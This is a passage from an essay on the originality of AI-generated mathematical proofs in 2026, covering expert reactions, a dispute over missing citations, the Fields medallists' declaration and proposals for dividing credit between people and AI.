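These experts mostly judge how strong a result is rather than whether its methods are new. On the originality of the zeta function proof, Leech and colleagues quote the verdict "nothing much", followed by a question mark. The proof contains a new sieve, but according to the paper, its main contribution is to make two existing methods compatible. Calegari's verdict could also be right, since a proof built mostly from known parts can still establish something that specialists thought was out of reach.

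Later opinions on this theorem deserve more weight than the first reactions. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts had worked through the proof by 19 October, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

### Would most human proofs pass?

Henry Yuen had a view similar to Sauer's of one of OpenAI's August proofs, which also built on his work. The proof concerns games in which two players share quantum particles but cannot communicate. If the players can't be sure of winning one game, their chance of winning every game falls as they play more games at once, and the problem is to determine how quickly. In 2016, Yuen proved that it falls at least as fast as an inverse power of the number of games, n, but left open whether it falls exponentially. With 100 games, a chance of 1/n is 1%, while a chance of 0.9ⁿ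 is about 0.003%.

Yuen wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the new proof starts where his own paper stopped and gets past the limits of his strategy. It uses techniques that he thought specialists in two other areas probably knew "in some collective fashion". The techniques may have been available, but nobody had combined them to solve this problem.

If a proof counted as original only when its techniques were new, most human proofs would not qualify either. Sauer repeated a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks that they reuse again and again. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI in early 2026 that there is a continuum between applying a well-known technique and developing a new one. He added that a new technique is arguably a combination of 100 different things.

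The astrophysicist Adam Frank raises another objection in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (2026). He points out that people gave the AI systems both the problems and the history of earlier work on them, and that mathematics, like chess, follows formal rules. Both points are true, but they also apply to human mathematicians. Doctoral students often get their problems from a supervisor and start by reading what others have tried. Frank's argument is stronger as a warning about the other sciences, where researchers need experiments to find out what there is to explain.

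Litt also warned about judging a problem's difficulty after seeing its solution. A proof often looks easy once someone has found it, so people may decide that any problem a machine solves wasn't hard. Xiaolei Wu, who studies group theory, noticed something similar on the day of the October release, when some people claimed that the solved problems in their fields were not so important. They could have been right about some of the problems, but their claim would be more convincing if they had made it before the release.

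Everyone who reacted to the October release knew that a machine had produced the proofs, which could have made them more generous or harsher. Blind review would help, as it did when Si and colleagues compared research proposals. Experts could rate the originality of human and machine proofs on similar problems, all rewritten in the same style.

### The misconduct complaint

OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 led to a more serious dispute. Howlett's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that experts were complaining about two of them within a week.

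One result in an OpenAI paper improved the best estimate of how densely balls can fill a space with a very large number of dimensions. Steven Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, said the proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator, and that OpenAI presented the argument as its own. He accused the company of ignoring earlier work "in a deliberate way" and said this pointed to research misconduct.

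In the other result, OpenAI's model answered a long-standing question by finding a group that is not sofic, meaning that simpler groups cannot approximate it in a particular way. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge and colleagues found that the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Fournier-Facio's complaint was milder than Miller's. He said OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper, and he blamed the company's publicity instead.

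OpenAI's announcement had said that none of the ten problems had seen progress on its main result for at least a decade. Fournier-Facio thought the two papers showed that people had not been stuck on soficity. OpenAI later reworded the claim to make it more accurate.

Miller's evidence supports his claim about priority much better than his claim about intent. Anyone can compare his 2016 paper with OpenAI's proof, but that comparison cannot show whether somebody at OpenAI knew about the paper and left it out. Two disputed results out of ten also cannot show that the company does this systematically. Still, a missing citation needs correcting even if the omission was accidental.

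Andreas Thom, who co-wrote both of the earlier papers on soficity, called the new argument "creative and at the same time elementary". So he saw something new in how the model combined ideas from his own work.

### How missing credit makes reuse look like invention

Readers of a proof usually assume that any step without a citation is either standard or new. Suppose a proof has ten steps, of which seven are standard, two come from a recent paper and one is new. The proof contributes one step, but if it doesn't cite the recent paper, it seems to contribute three.

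The proof checker Lean cannot detect a missing citation, because citations play no part in the logic of a proof. The few people who know the uncited paper are the most likely to notice, but they may not see the new proof for weeks. A language model doesn't normally keep a record of which training texts influenced an answer, so whoever writes up the result has to search for earlier work. If the model used different terms from the earlier work, the search can fail, as it did for some of the proposals that Gupta and Pruthi examined. According to Scientific American, language models often repeat human ideas without attribution.

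Even if a model worked out Miller's argument independently, the argument would be new only to the model. Independent rediscovery would still show more about the model's ability than copying would, but experts usually can't tell from the proof whether the model rediscovered the argument or copied it.

Unpublished work is even harder to trace. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had spent a year on the Navier–Stokes problem with Alpöge, and they had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. When he learned that an OpenAI model had produced a solution, he was concerned that OpenAI might have trained it on those sessions, according to *anaguma's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. His concern is not evidence that this happened, but if it did, a search of published papers would not reveal it.

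### The Fields medallists' declaration

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a joint declaration on 11 September 2026. One of them posted it on his blog (Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). The medallists accepted that AI could now solve major problems in many fields, but argued that AI companies were harming mathematics by using such problems as a benchmark.

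They argue that a solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign that somebody had gained a new insight. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution, until a student could learn it from a textbook. Solving a problem is therefore "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. If companies produce solutions faster than people can absorb them, the number of solved problems can rise without a matching rise in understanding.

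The medallists also objected that rushed announcements leave no time to isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work, raising "severe attribution and plagiarism questions". But they did not deny that machines can have new ideas, and wrote of "AI-conceived ideas" that would never become "fully alive" unless mathematicians developed them. The declaration is mainly about the value of AI's results and who can use them, so it is weak evidence against their originality.

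By 18 September, more than 7,000 people had signed. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, objected in a reply that appears in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that what counts as understanding changes over time. His example was the human proof that classifies the finite simple groups, which fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen works for a company that builds AI systems, but his example is fair.

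Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, did not sign, but his explanation, Gowers (2026), *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, begins with a story that shows why a problem can be valuable to someone who fails to solve it. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and looked at the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6. He discovered for himself a known rule, that repeatedly taking differences between successive nth powers always leads to a constant equal to n! (1 × 2 × … × n).

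### Aaronson's defence

Aaronson agreed that human understanding should remain central, but he rejected the idea that companies should leave open problems alone. He thought nobody had shown that holding back would benefit the public and not only mathematicians' careers. He also argued that anyone is free to work on a mathematical problem, and that a ban would be impossible to enforce once similar models were widely available.

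Aaronson was responding partly to the Association for Human Mathematics, which had condemned the October release and said that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". He imagined the mathematician G. H. Hardy saying the same to Srinivasa Ramanujan, who had sent Hardy pages of unexpected formulas.

Aaronson did not claim that the results were useful in practice. One is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout signal processing. It breaks a barrier that had stood since the 1960s, but in theory it would save far less than a billionth of the work on a billion numbers. Aaronson expected the benefit to come later, when people understood the ideas behind the results and used them for other things. His defence therefore depends on people doing the slow work of understanding that the medallists want to protect.

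Henry Wilton, who cared about more than a dozen of the solved problems, saw reason to worry about that work because open problems give mathematicians structure and long-term goals. He also said that the quality of OpenAI's write-ups varied wildly, and estimated that checking and digesting the proofs would take months.

### Ways of dividing credit

In *Evaluating mathematical merit* (2026), Qi Guo of Renmin University of China suggests judging a paper by what is left after subtracting everything standard AI tools could reproduce. A calculation that a tool could do would earn no credit, even if a person did it by hand. People would still earn credit for choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating concepts, organising a theory and taking responsibility for the result. Guo would apply the same standard to every paper, because nobody can reliably detect hidden AI use from writing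 style.

The amount of credit would depend on which tool counts as standard. About a month before Yuen saw OpenAI's proof, he tried GPT-5.5 on the same problem, and it made little progress. A person who solved the problem then would have earned nearly full credit if GPT-5.5 were the standard, but perhaps none if OpenAI's unreleased model were. Contamination would also be a problem, because a tool trained on a paper can reproduce ideas it could not have found itself. A fair test would need a model trained before the paper appeared and a prompt that did not give away the main idea.

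Guo's method also measures only the human contribution. It subtracts the machine's part in the same way whether that part is a routine calculation or a brilliant argument, so it can't show whether the machine's part was original.

Authorship practices are inconsistent. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026). OpenAI signs papers as a company, and Anthropic lists Claude as an author. Readers can tell from a company's name on a paper whom to hold responsible, but not who had which idea.

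A short account of each contribution would be more informative. In his note on the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge wrote that he set out to combine two ideas from a simpler problem and guided the work to the right setting. He credited Claude with the length of the chain of theta lifts, among dozens of other surprises. He did not say which of them first thought of using a chain, only that the earlier ideas "led us to examine" one, so even a direct account can leave the most important question unanswered.

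Calegari was unsure how much of Alpöge's success came from skill with AI and how much from access to better models and more computing power. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), he called an AI-assisted proof "a new kind of intellectual achievement" and predicted that today's arguments over recognition would later seem peculiar.

### What a survey could settle

Finding out how common each view is among mathematicians would require surveying a random sample rather than relying on volunteers. It would be better to ask them about specific results, because forecasts of what AI will be able to do would reveal little about whether an existing proof is original. Employees of AI companies may know more about how a model reached a result, but their employers benefit when people think highly of AI. Independent scientists in the result's field would be better judges, because they could say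 whether and where they had seen a method before. But an idea that none of them recognised might still come from a field they don't know.

Expert opinion about AI can also go out of date within months. In early 2026, Litt said that models had not really succeeded at problems that require creativity. In October, Wu found almost all the major open problems in group theory on OpenAI's list. He had expected this to happen about a year later.
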